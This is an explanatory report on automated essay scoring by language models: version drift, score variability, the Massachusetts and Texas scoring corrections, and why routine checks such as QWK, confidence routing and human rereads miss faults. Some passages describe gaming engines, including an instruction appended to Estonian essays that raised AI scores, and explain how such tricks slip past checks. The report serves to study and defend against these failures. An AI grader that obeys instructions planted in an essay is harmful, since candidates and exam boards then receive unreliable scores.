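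The rating scale makes the shift look larger. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in all but two of the 475 reviews in the main sample, so a change of one point usually reverses the verdict. The versions agreed better about which papers were stronger. Guo also asked each model where a paper ranked among all submissions, and the two Opus versions' answers on 57 papers correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 or 0.94 for two runs of the same version. The update therefore changed the standard for acceptance much more than the ranking.

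Telling the models the acceptance rate didn't help. When Guo added that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 92% of the papers in a smaller sample, and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 12%.

Guo then removed the ratings from the written reviews and had each version rate both versions' comments. Replacing the older version's comments with the newer one's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini, averaged over the two rating versions. In a standardised rewrite of the comments, Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another language model judged that the papers supported 83% of the newer version's criticisms and 87% of the older one's. So the newer version mostly found additional faults, and few of them seem to have been invented.

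This makes it hard to say which version was right. Human reviewers of the smaller samples favoured acceptance in about 30% of their reviews, so the older version was probably too generous and the newer one too strict. Guo will compare the models with the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026. Either way, a cut-off set with one version would have badly misled a conference that applied it to the other. A rule to flag every paper rated below 3 would have caught 4 of 22 papers under Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 under Opus 5.5.

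In eleven comparisons between consecutive model generations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the acceptance rate fell by 25 to 71 percentage points in six but changed by no more than 12 in the other five. Exam scoring may be steadier than peer review, because an exam rubric usually describes each score more precisely. But in Sunkavalli's study, the models' severity changed even though they had the official ENEM rubric.

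### Different scores from the same model

A language model produces a score by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and then choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable option, so the same essay should get the same score every time.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always make scores repeatable. Casabianca and colleagues found that at this setting a fine-tuned Llama model repeated its scores perfectly, but GPT-4 didn't. They don't identify the cause. One plausible explanation is that a hosted service processes requests in changing groups, which can alter the rounding in its calculations. If scores of 3 and 4 are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change the result. In Sunkavalli's study, one newer model was fully consistent at temperature zero while others weren't.

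This variation affects individuals much more than averages. In Sunkavalli's main experiment, run at a temperature of 0.7, repeated scores for the same essay had a variance of 1,877 across the twelve models, or a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000. That could easily decide the result for a candidate near the pass mark. But the average of 977 essays would vary by only about 43 ÷ √977 = 1.4 points, because the random differences mostly cancel out. A shift of 133 points doesn't cancel out, because it affects the whole cohort in the same direction.

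Scoring each essay several times and averaging the results reduces random variation. With three runs, the standard deviation falls from 43 to 25 points. Averaging does not change how harsh or generous the model is. Lowering the temperature to zero also has little effect on severity: it moved the average score by no more than 9 points for any model.

Rewording the prompt can also change how a model scores. Sunkavalli had the models score some essays with a reworded rubric and compared their order from harshest to most generous under each wording. About one pair of models in 18 changed places for the Portuguese essays, and more than one pair in five did for the English essays. A programme that rewords its prompt has therefore changed its scoring model, even if the provider has changed nothing.

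### The choice of training set-up

Developers of trained models make many choices that candidates never hear about. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, Gui (2026) treats these choices as a source of error, just as testing specialists treat the choice of human scorer. Gui paired each of six language models, which turned essays into lists of numbers, with each of four methods of turning those numbers into a score. All 24 configurations were trained on the same essays. Each then gave scores from 0 to 15 to 600 other essays by 300 candidates for the First Certificate in English, a Cambridge exam.

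Gui divided the variance in the scores into parts. One part, 1.158, came from lasting differences between candidates. The rest came from differences between the two tasks, between configurations, and from combinations of these. Dependability is the share that comes from the candidates:

dependability = candidate variance ÷ (candidate variance + error variance)

An exam normally uses just one configuration. If that configuration scores both of a candidate's essays, the error variance is about 1.52, so dependability is 1.158 ÷ (1.158 + 1.52) = 0.43. Averaging all 24 configurations lowers the error variance to about 0.36 and raises dependability to 0.76.

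The figure of 0.43 is a lower bound, because the calculation counts all unexplained variation as error. The scoring models were also weak, since even the best of the 24 configurations reached a QWK of only 0.65 to 0.69 with examiners, below the customary threshold of 0.70. Stronger models would presumably agree with one another more often.

The configurations mostly disagreed about particular candidates and essays. Constant differences, where one configuration is harsher than another on every essay, accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. Switching an engine from one configuration to another could therefore change many candidates' results while barely changing the average score, so a check on severity would miss it.

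Configuration also affected how much the models' scores shifted on new questions. When Gui applied models trained on the 2000 exam to essays by 78 candidates from 2001, the models' scores shifted by 1.64 points on average, five times as much as the examiners' marks. Depending on the scoring method, the shift ranged from 0.86 to 2.34 points. The sample is small, but it shows that two engines trained on the same data can drift by different amounts on the same new essays.

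Gui kept the random starting point of training fixed. Retraining with a different one would probably add some variation of its own.

### Pinning a version

A programme that uses a hosted model can pin it by requesting one dated version instead of an alias, as Sunkavalli and Guo both recommend. Pinning prevents a provider's update from changing scores halfway through marking and lets the programme decide when to move to a newer model.

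It works only while the provider keeps the old version available. Casabianca and colleagues warn that hosted versions have end dates that users don't control, and consider such services unsuitable where scores must stay consistent for a long time. In Sunkavalli's study, the provider reclassified Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model between the Portuguese and the English essays and refused further requests from the study's account. The study continued with eleven models. An exam board in the same position would have had to find a replacement partway through its marking.

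New models also come out quickly compared with how often exams are held. According to Guo, Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. A programme that tests once a year and always uses the latest version would have a different scorer at every sitting.

Pinning may not keep scores constant, even before the end date. A dated name identifies the model, but the provider can still change the software that runs it. The model's scores may also vary between runs, as GPT-4's did.

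A downloaded model that runs on the programme's own computers has no end date. Zhang and Yang could compare exact versions because they had the files. Casabianca and colleagues agree that running the model locally gives a programme more control, though they would still monitor the scores. But the programme has to maintain the system itself and can only use models whose developers allow downloads.

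A frozen model also has the weaknesses of any old scoring model, because candidates' writing keeps changing and candidates have longer to learn what the model rewards. Eventually the programme will want a new version even if nobody forces it to switch.

Pinning is most useful for preparing for that switch. While both versions are available, the programme can score the same essays with each and measure how far the results differ. Once the provider withdraws the old version, the programme can compare the two only on essays the old version has already scored. If it hasn't kept those essays and their scores, it can no longer measure the change directly.

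## Two state testing programmes where scores were corrected

An ordinary fault in a live system can also produce wrong scores, without any gaming or change in how candidates write. In 2025 Massachusetts corrected about 1,400 essay scores after a technical problem. In 2026 Texas raised more than 13,300 reading scores after people rescored the answers, though it is much less clear how many of the original scores were mistakes.

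### Massachusetts before the fault

The Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS) tests pupils in the state's public schools. The Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE), which runs it, tried automated scoring before relying on it. According to DESE's *Analyzing the Use of Automated Scoring on Next-Generation MCAS Essays* (2019), an engine first rescored one essay question from 2017, after pupils had their results, and agreed closely with expert human scorers. DESE then had the engine rescore nearly 400,000 responses to one essay question per grade from the 2018 tests for grades 3 to 8 and a short-answer question from grade 4.

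Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes the checks on live scoring. In grades 3 to 8, the engine scores each essay first, and people also score 10% as a check. If the engine can't score an essay, a person does. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the engine and one from a person. Only people score the shorter written answers.

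### A zero that should have been a six

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, described three essays to Boston.com (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had a score of 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a 6.

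Trained scorers often differ by a point, so the first essay alone would have been weak evidence. A six-point difference is hard to explain as a difference of opinion. It also matters a great deal to the pupil, because six points is an eighth of the whole English test in grade 5 (48 points) and slightly more in grades 3 and 4 (44 points). However, the 6 was Crocker-Roberge's own mark, and the official rescore may have been different.

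DESE said that a temporary technical issue had affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated, had the affected essays rescored, and rechecked the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 June | DESE records a training session for schools on using early results |
| Mid-July | The Lowell teacher reports the scores |
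| Early August | DESE resolves the problem, by its own account |
| 6–11 August | Schools can formally report discrepancies |
| 17 September | Boston.com covers the errors, following a report by the broadcaster NBC10 |
| Late September | DESE is due to publish official results |

DESE said it learned of the problem during the "discrepancy period", when schools can challenge preliminary results. Boston.com placed the teacher's report in that period too. But Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) shows the formal period didn't open until 6 August, about three weeks after the teacher reported the problem. DESE may have used the term loosely to mean the whole summer, or Lowell may have waited before contacting the state. The public accounts don't give the date DESE first heard of the problem.

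Schools could reasonably have waited to report a wrong essay score. In the June training session, Cullen and Kelley (2025), in *Using MCAS Early Release Data*, told them to hold most potential discrepancies until August. The examples were administrative, such as a wrong student number or an unrecorded medical absence, and didn't include a wrong essay score. One slide listed essays under "hand-scored items", although only the engine had scored most essays in grades 3 to 8.

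The early release also included only about half of the essays from those grades. Teachers could not yet compare the rest with their scores, so if the Lowell essay had been in the other half, the teacher would have seen a surprising zero without the essay itself.

### What Massachusetts hasn't explained

DESE's reported statements don't identify the technical issue. The model may have misjudged the essays, or another part of the system may have failed to send it the full text or record its score correctly. Any of these faults could give a good essay a zero. The 2018 trial would probably not have exposed a fault in sending essays or recording scores, because it tested how well the engine scored essays outside live testing.

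The statements also leave out when the fault began, how Cognia identified the 1,400 essays, and whether any of their scores were too high. Without knowing how Cognia found them, outsiders can't judge whether it found every affected essay.

DESE said the errors affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays is nearly ten per district. Some students write two essays, but even if every affected student had two wrong scores, the average would be almost five students per district. Perhaps most of the districts had one or two affected students and a few large ones had many.

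We also don't know whether the 10% human check caught any of the errors. If they were spread evenly, human scorers should have read at least 140 of the affected essays. That is too few to change the average agreement much across some 75,000 checked essays, but anybody who looked at the largest disagreements should have noticed an essay scored 6 by a human and 0 by the machine. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% might not be enough. A larger sample would have corrected more scores, but the existing one may already have been enough to reveal the fault.

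### Texas and its hybrid system

Texas began using an engine to score the written answers on its STAAR tests in December 2023. The first results caused an outcry because many more students than before received zeros on writing questions. State officials gave explanations other than the engine, including the large number of students retaking the exam. A jump in zeros could come from weaker candidates, harsher scoring or both, and nobody can tell which from the totals alone.

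In spring 2024 the engine and human scorers together handled 9.69 million responses to 24 reading and writing questions. The Texas Education Agency's technical report gives the number that went to people for each of the three reasons described earlier:

| Reason for human scoring | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
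| Unusual text or scores | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The low-confidence share is well above a tenth because the original and retrained models each flagged the tenth of responses they scored with the least confidence, and the two groups only partly overlapped.

The report's main finding is that every question met the full set of criteria on the random sample. This is useful evidence because the sample was large and the human scorers couldn't see the engine's scores. But Cambium evaluated its own engine, and the criteria were easier to meet for essays than for short answers. An essay's total already combines two readers' scores, so there was no second human total to compare with the engine's. Cambium therefore required only a QWK of at least 0.70 and a small enough difference in averages.

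The tenth-grade question that passed overall, with a gap of 4.6 percentage points, would have failed for two groups. The gap was 5.5 points for boys and 5.8 for students still learning English, both above the exact limit of 5.25.

### From 2,758 requests to 64,489

Texas schools can ask the state to have a person rescore an answer. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026, about twice as many as the year before.

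Rachel White, an education professor at the University of Texas at Austin, sees the rise as a sign that teachers who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, thinks more districts have learned about automated scoring and their option to request a review. Both explanations could be right, but the number of requests doesn't show how much each contributed.

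Districts also have strong reasons to request rescoring. The state grades every school and district from A to F, largely on STAAR results. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out. Houston ISD posts strongest gains in Algebra I* (2026) reports that eight districts were due to be under state control in the coming school year, six of them because of repeated failing grades. A request costs $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes.

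In 2026 the state also began rescoring essays automatically and for free when a student was one point below the next of the four performance levels, according to the full version of Menchaca's article published by KSAT, a San Antonio television station. Some districts used the money they saved to have other students' essays rescored. One district said it submitted students who were two points short because the state was already covering those who were one point short.

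If all 13,300 increases came from requests, about 21% of requests succeeded. The previous year's rate would have been about 31%, since there were roughly half as many increases from a third as many requests. Districts may have already submitted their strongest cases, or automatic rescoring may have dealt with some of those cases first, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the original scoring improved.

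Results also varied widely between districts. KSAT asked districts around San Antonio how their requests had turned out, and Dallas gave its own figures to the Tribune:

| District | Tests submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | More than 5,100 | 34% received a higher score |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, grades 3–8 | 452 | 133 scores changed (29%) |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, high school English | 145 | 11 scores changed (8%) |
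| Northside | 60 | 3 students reached a higher level (5%) |
| Somerset | 4 | 3 received a higher score |

Northside's figure looks low partly because a student's score can rise without reaching a higher level. The districts also chose their cases in different ways. Northside used a model to identify campuses and submitted tests from only one. Somerset found that the state had already rescored most of the answers its schools had flagged, and submitted only four more. North East, another San Antonio district, reviewed its students' scores and submitted nothing.

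### Why a higher score may not mean the first was wrong

Another reader can raise a score even when the first scorer, whether a person or the engine, applied the rubric competently, because readers often disagree. In the 2024 random sample, two people gave an essay the same score for ideas 60% to 69% of the time, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Because only students just below a level get an automatic rescore, ordinary disagreement between first and second scores raises results. Suppose the state rescores 1,000 essays by students who are one point below the next level. A second reader raises 200 of the scores and lowers another 200, so the average stays the same. The 200 students whose scores rise all reach the next level, while most of those whose scores fall stay at the level they had. Students just above the line, some of whom got there by luck, aren't automatically rescored. The number of students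 at the higher level therefore rises by about 200, even though the first scores were neither too harsh nor too generous on average.

This doesn't make the corrections unfair to the students who receive them. Dallas officials estimated that the automatic and requested rescores together helped five schools improve their grades. But the number of improvements isn't a count of proven scoring errors.

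The state's figure, by contrast, could understate the error rate. Scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests, but that total includes millions of answers that nobody scored again. The figure equals the error rate only if all of those answers had the right score.

### Were machine scores more accurate than human ones?

Of the scores the state raised in 2026, the engine had given 58% and people had given 42%. The engine scores far more answers, so one might conclude that it makes fewer mistakes. If people scored a quarter of all answers and districts questioned human and machine scores equally often, the calculation would be:

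machine: 58 ÷ 75 = 0.77

human: 42 ÷ 25 = 1.68

Each number is the scorer's share of the corrections divided by its share of the answers. On these assumptions, either of which could be wrong, corrections were a little less than half as frequent for machine scores.

The first problem is that human scorers get harder answers. In 2024, 58% of the responses they received were sent to them because the engine had low confidence in its score. People also find these responses harder to score. On short answers, two people agreed 84.8% of the time in the random sample but only 78.9% of the time in the low-confidence group. The engine's agreement with the human score fell further, from 87.1% to 72.5%. Human scores would therefore change more often than engine scores on a second reading, even if people were as accurate as the engine on any given answer.

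Some answers are also too poor for their scores to be worth disputing. In 2024 about one essay in ten received an automatic zero, usually for being very short or mostly copied. These zeros count as machine scores, and including them makes machine scoring look more accurate, because few districts would risk $50 to dispute the score of an eight-word essay. Human scoring also looks more accurate than it otherwise would, because people gave zeros to nearly all the responses that the engine sent them for unfamiliar vocabulary, and districts would have little reason to dispute those either.

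The other problem is the choice of requests. The reported figures divide the successful requests by original scorer but don't do the same for all 64,489. The comparison depends on that missing number:

| Share of disputed scores that came from the engine | Success rate for machine scores | Success rate for human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 45% | 27% | 16% |

The table is again based on the assumption that all the increases came from requests. The share could well be below 75%, because an ambiguous essay is more likely to go to a person in the first place and may also be more likely to get a score that surprises a teacher. But if districts can tell which scores came from the engine and distrust those more, the share could be above 75%.

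The random sample from 2024 allows a fairer comparison, because neither the engine nor a district chose which answers to include. On short answers, the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time, slightly more often than two people matched each other. That supports the state's view that the engine does about as well as a human scorer on typical short answers. The sample can't show whether the engine and the people make the same mistakes, and it doesn't cover 2026.

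An agency spokesperson said that going back to scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results.

### A different correction in September 2026

About a month before the rescoring figures came out, Texas announced that roughly 27,200 students would receive extra credit on their reading tests, about twice the number of score increases from the rescoring described above. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) quotes the state's spokesperson as saying that the engine had scored none of these answers, which would mean it was not to blame.

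They were "text entry" answers, in which a student types a number, a word or a short phrase. Each year, content experts look for answers that deserve credit but don't fit the original scoring rules. For example, they may accept "ferst" where the correct answer is "first". In 2026 their review covered more than 1.6 million tests, raising the scores on 1.7% of them and lowering none. Nine schools and five districts received a better grade as a result.

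### Who notices a wrong score

In Massachusetts, a teacher reading pupils' essays found a fault that the state's own checks had missed. In Texas, districts applied most of the pressure for a second reading. Unlike a distant scorer, teachers know how a pupil usually writes, so a zero for a good writer immediately looks wrong to them.

Finding errors this way requires someone with access to the essay, time to read it and a reason to object. Only about 250 of Texas's roughly 1,200 districts and charter systems requested rescoring in 2026. Students elsewhere qualified for automatic rescoring only if they were one point below a level.

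Schools also have far more reason to report a score that is too low than one that is too high. A student who gained two points by padding an essay or memorising a template is unlikely to complain, and the school benefits from the higher score. Neither state's corrections are evidence of gaming, and complaints from schools would be a poor way to detect it.

They also provide no evidence of drift. Massachusetts attributed its errors to a temporary technical issue, and there was no sign that pupils' writing or the scoring model had changed. In Texas, requests rose as more districts learned about rescoring and new rules made it cheaper to try, so they could have risen even if the engine had applied the same standard to every essay in all three years.

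## Why routine quality checks miss these failures

A testing programme usually monitors a scoring model with the same statistics it used to approve the model: QWK, the rate of exact matches and the difference between average scores. It may also have people reread a sample of responses, send responses the model scored with low confidence to a human scorer, and let candidates appeal. In Massachusetts, people reread 10% of the essays, but a teacher found the fault before they did.

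### Rare errors in large averages

In the earlier table of 100 essays, the person and the model agreed on 80 and differed by one point on 20. Multiplying every cell by 100 gives 10,000 essays and leaves QWK at 0.80. Suppose 100 of the 2,500 essays that deserve a 0 use a trick that earns them a 2, the top score.

The upper sum in the QWK formula was 2,000. Each of these essays adds 2² = 4, so the sum rises to 2,400. The lower sum stays at 10,000, and QWK falls to 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The last column of the table shows what happens if 250 essays use the trick.

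| Check | Customary limit | No trick | 100 essays | 250 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWK | At least 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Exact matches | About 5 points below the human rate | 80% | 79% | 77.5% |
| Standardised difference in averages | −0.15 to 0.15 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

If two human scorers agree with each other as well as the model originally agreed with the human scorer, the model passes every check, even in the last column, where one in ten of the worthless essays has received full marks.

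Anyone who looked at individual cells in the same data would see the trick. The original table had no essays with a human score of 0 and a model score of 2. The new table has 100, and a random sample of a tenth of the essays would include about ten of them.

The Massachusetts fault was rarer still, affecting about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%. An engine that normally matches the human score on 70% of essays would lose only 0.70 × 0.19 = 0.13 percentage points of agreement even if the fault made every affected score wrong, because 30% of those scores would have disagreed with the human score anyway. If people reread 75,000 essays chosen at random, the standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone moves the agreement rate, would be √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 75,000), or 0.17 points. The drop would therefore be too small to distinguish from chance. Rereading all 750,000 essays would cut the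 standard error to 0.05 points, but a new set of questions could easily change agreement by more than 0.13 points.

Averages can also hide large errors that cancel out, as in the attacks that raise some marks and lower others to keep accuracy steady. This can happen without an attacker. In the study of Brazilian practice essays, Sunkavalli found that language models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high on average, out of 1,000, and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because some essays were in the weakest fifth only because a human scorer had been unusually harsh. Sunkavalli therefore checked the pattern on English essays with two human scores, using one to sort the essays and the other to judge the models. The pattern remained clear on two of the four question sets, vanished on one and reversed on the other. Where it holds, a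 model whose average score is exactly right could still score weak writers too high and strong writers too low.

A programme that looks only at an overall figure sometimes misses very little. Gui divided exam essays into three groups by how unpredictable their vocabulary was and found that the dependability of the scores differed only slightly between them, at 0.88, 0.87 and 0.84.

### One threshold for every test

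The 0.70 threshold for QWK applies to every test, but the highest QWK a model can reach depends on the human scores. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows how to estimate that maximum for a particular set of essays.

In the simplest case, the ceiling depends on reliability (r), the share of the variance in human scores that comes from real differences between essays. Two human scorers then have a QWK of about r with each other. A perfect model, which always gives the score an essay deserves, has a QWK of about 2r ÷ (1 + r) with either scorer.

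| Reliability | QWK between two people | QWK of a perfect model | Margin above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | None |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The threshold would reject a perfect model on the first test. It leaves the widest margin on the third, where the human scores are most reliable and a faulty model should be easiest to spot. The companion rule, that QWK should be no more than 0.10 below the human figure, reduces that margin to 0.15.

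*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes that QWK depends on how widely the scores are spread. A more varied group of candidates can therefore hide a worse model. If the person and the model each give 40 essays a 0, 20 a 1 and 40 a 2, they can differ by one point on 32 of the 100 essays and still have a QWK of 0.80. The original table had the same QWK with only 20 such differences.

This change would show up in the rate of exact matches, which drops from 80% to 68%. Wood and colleagues quote the testing company CTB, which monitors exact matches separately from QWK.

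Different statistics can lead to opposite verdicts on the same question. ETS researchers have proposed the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which measures how much better a model predicts the deserved score than guessing the average every time. A perfect model gets 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average gets 0. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised difference of 0.01, both comfortably within the limits, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. A gap this wide is hard to explain if all three figures describe the same responses. It may partly reflect a small sample, because PRMSE requires responses with more than one human score. Still, a programme that calculated only QWK and the standardised difference would have had no reason to investigate.

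### Correlation and severity

Correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a model whose scores were all two points below the human scores would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

Researchers still often rely on correlation. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies. It could use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) for 38 of them, with values from 0.00 to 0.97, but had to use a correlation for another 22.

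Models whose scores correlate about equally well with human scores can still differ widely in how harshly they mark. Sunkavalli's twelve models all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so anyone choosing by that measure would have seen little difference between them. But the most generous, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. That 219-point gap averages about 44 points on each of the exam's five skills, more than the 40 points between neighbouring marks.

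On the English essays, the harshest and most generous models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the question set, while two trained people differed by about 1%. This exaggerates the contrast because it compares the extremes of eleven models with a single pair of people, but after allowing for that, Sunkavalli still found that the models varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

QWK was a poor guide to which models were harsh, even though severity affects it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 127 points below the human average and had a QWK of 0.36. Qwen3 32B scored only 55 points below, but its QWK was lower, at 0.24.

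Severity matters most where there is a pass mark. Nova Lite's average score was 148 points below the human average, yet its correlation with human scores was 0.47, not far from the other models'. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays would have passed on their human score and failed on Nova Lite's.

Newer models can be just as far off. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven of them with the teaching assistants who marked 56 student projects out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants, 0.74, but its marks averaged 41 points lower than theirs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest correlation, 0.46, but averaged only 6 points lower on the 50 projects it marked. A course that chose its grader by correlation would have chosen Opus 5.5 and failed a great many students. The models used a slightly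 different rubric and had no report on whether the students' code ran, which may explain some of the harshness.

Automated scores can have a correlation close to 1 with human scores and still be biased. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 with a human grader on 20 handwritten exams, but the automated totals were 0.68 marks too high on average. That difference matters little to most students, but it could change the grade of a student near a boundary.

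Choosing a model by its QWK carries a similar risk. In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models to mark data-mining exam answers worth 5, 8 or 10 points. The model with the highest QWK, 0.677, gave 1.87 points too many on average. The researchers instead chose a model with a QWK of 0.669 and almost no bias.

### Confident and wrong

Routing by confidence should send human markers the responses that a model is likely to score wrongly. It can work well with ordinary answers. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) reports a method that raised accuracy from 70.4% to about 90% by setting aside the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence. This implies that the answers set aside contained roughly four-fifths of the errors, though people would then have to mark those answers.

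How well a model's stated confidence separates its right judgements from its wrong ones depends heavily on the model. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had three small models make 2,100 judgements about whether students had explained their mathematics correctly, and state how likely each judgement was to be right. On AUC, where 0.5 is chance, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.86, GPT-5.4 nano 0.76 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.68. Gemini used only three confidence values, almost all near 100%, so there was no useful place to put a cut-off.

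Three larger models did worse on the psychology essays from British universities. According to *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, each gave nearly the same confidence every time, around 60 out of 100 for Claude, 88 for Gemini and 77 for GPT. Claude's confidence had no relation to the size of its errors. Gemini and GPT tended to make slightly larger errors when they reported higher confidence.

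Burleigh's results also suggest that when confidence scores do work, they partly measure how borderline a case is. All three small models had lower confidence on cases where human experts had disagreed. A gamed response may not be borderline, so a check for low confidence can miss it.

For example, a model might calculate the probability that an essay deserves the top score as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(5 − x)), where x measures how sophisticated the vocabulary is. A good essay with x = 6 gets a probability of 73%, and an excellent one with x = 8 gets 95%. A nonsense essay full of very rare words might have x = 15, far higher than any honest candidate would score, and its probability would be 99.995%. Because the model's confidence keeps rising with x, routing the least confident scores to people would send them the nonsense essay last.

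There is little public evidence on how confident scoring models are when they score gamed responses, but some of it fits this example. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) reports that neural models of the time still gave high scores with high confidence after researchers altered up to a quarter of a response.

Gamed short answers are harder to tell from correct ones on some questions than on others. When Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues compared simulated gaming with real answers to medical questions, the gamed answers to one question overlapped heavily with the correct ones, while those to another were separate. Their scoring model gives an answer the same mark as a similar stored answer, so it could easily accept a gamed answer in the overlap.

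A model's confidence can also become misleading when honest responses change. Raikote and colleagues found that fine-tuned graders could be 99% confident in a wrong score. Their remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts the model's stated confidence by a single number, chosen using answers with known scores so that confidence matches accuracy. The right number differs from one set of answers to the next. On the data-mining exam, the correction made the model more confident, which is hard to reconcile with their general claim that such models are overconfident.

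They then simulated several rounds of routing on school science questions that were new to the model, retraining it on the corrected scores after each round. In one round, the model's scores had a QWK of 0.41 with the known scores on the answers it kept, barely better than the 0.33 on those it passed to a person. In the next round, the figures were 0.72 and 0.50. A programme that judged the first of these rounds by measurements from the second would have trusted the routing far too much.

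Other fields have studied this more directly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank to zero as the images became more degraded. For the most overconfident models, discarding those predictions reduced accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) includes a test on cancer images from a different hospital system and warns that models can become confidently wrong as new data differs more from the training data. Both findings come from images, but a scoring engine that routes essays by confidence also assumes that its least confident predictions are the most likely to be wrong.

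A fixed quota makes the problem harder to notice. If a programme always sends people the tenth of responses that the model scored with the least confidence, the share sent stays the same however unusual the responses become.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

Having a second language model score each response is an inexpensive check, but it adds less information than an independent judge would, because the models' errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. Those ten models provide as much information as about 3.5 independent judges, or 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21). A hundred models with the same average correlation would provide only as much as about 4.6. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

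Human raters make some of the same mistakes as scoring models. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that people often gave longer essays higher scores, and that both they and the models tended to give higher marks to essays that were harder to read. A second reading by a person will therefore confirm an inflated score if padding also impresses the human reader, or if the essay uses a memorised template that the reader has never seen before.

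Human checks are much better at catching obvious manipulation. When Karjus and colleagues added an instruction to the end of Estonian trial essays, scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, and every essay gained at least 2 points. They expect a person in the process would probably notice the added sentence.

A checker who sees the machine's score first may be reluctant to move far from it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with an incorrect suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The correct mark was either 8 or 2, and the teachers could work it out from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Half of the teachers, chosen at random, believed the suggested mark came from an AI system, and the rest believed it came from a colleague.

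| Mark deserved | Average remaining error, mark from a colleague | Average remaining error, mark from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (suggested mark too harsh) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 (suggested mark too lenient) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Every suggested mark was off by three points. When the mark was too harsh, the AI label made teachers correct it less, and the difference was statistically significant. When it was too lenient, the kind of error that benefits a candidate who games the engine, the label made no clear difference, but about 60% of the error remained under either label.

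Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate they would have been without one. Some teachers may have given credit for effort or disagreed that one correct answer in five deserved exactly 2. But real essays have no list of correct answers, and errors in them are usually harder to see.

A checker's opinion of AI may also affect how many errors they correct. The reluctance to correct harsh AI marks was clearest among younger teachers and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked data that an AI system had extracted from tables of emissions figures, and those who liked AI more left more of its errors uncorrected.

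Seeing a model's output can still help scorers when that output is usually right. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), experts' QWK rose from 0.71 to 0.77 when they could see a language model's assessment, while the model alone reached 0.73. This is a good reason to show scorers the assessment when the aim is a better score, but the resulting scores are a poor check on the model because they are no longer independent of it.

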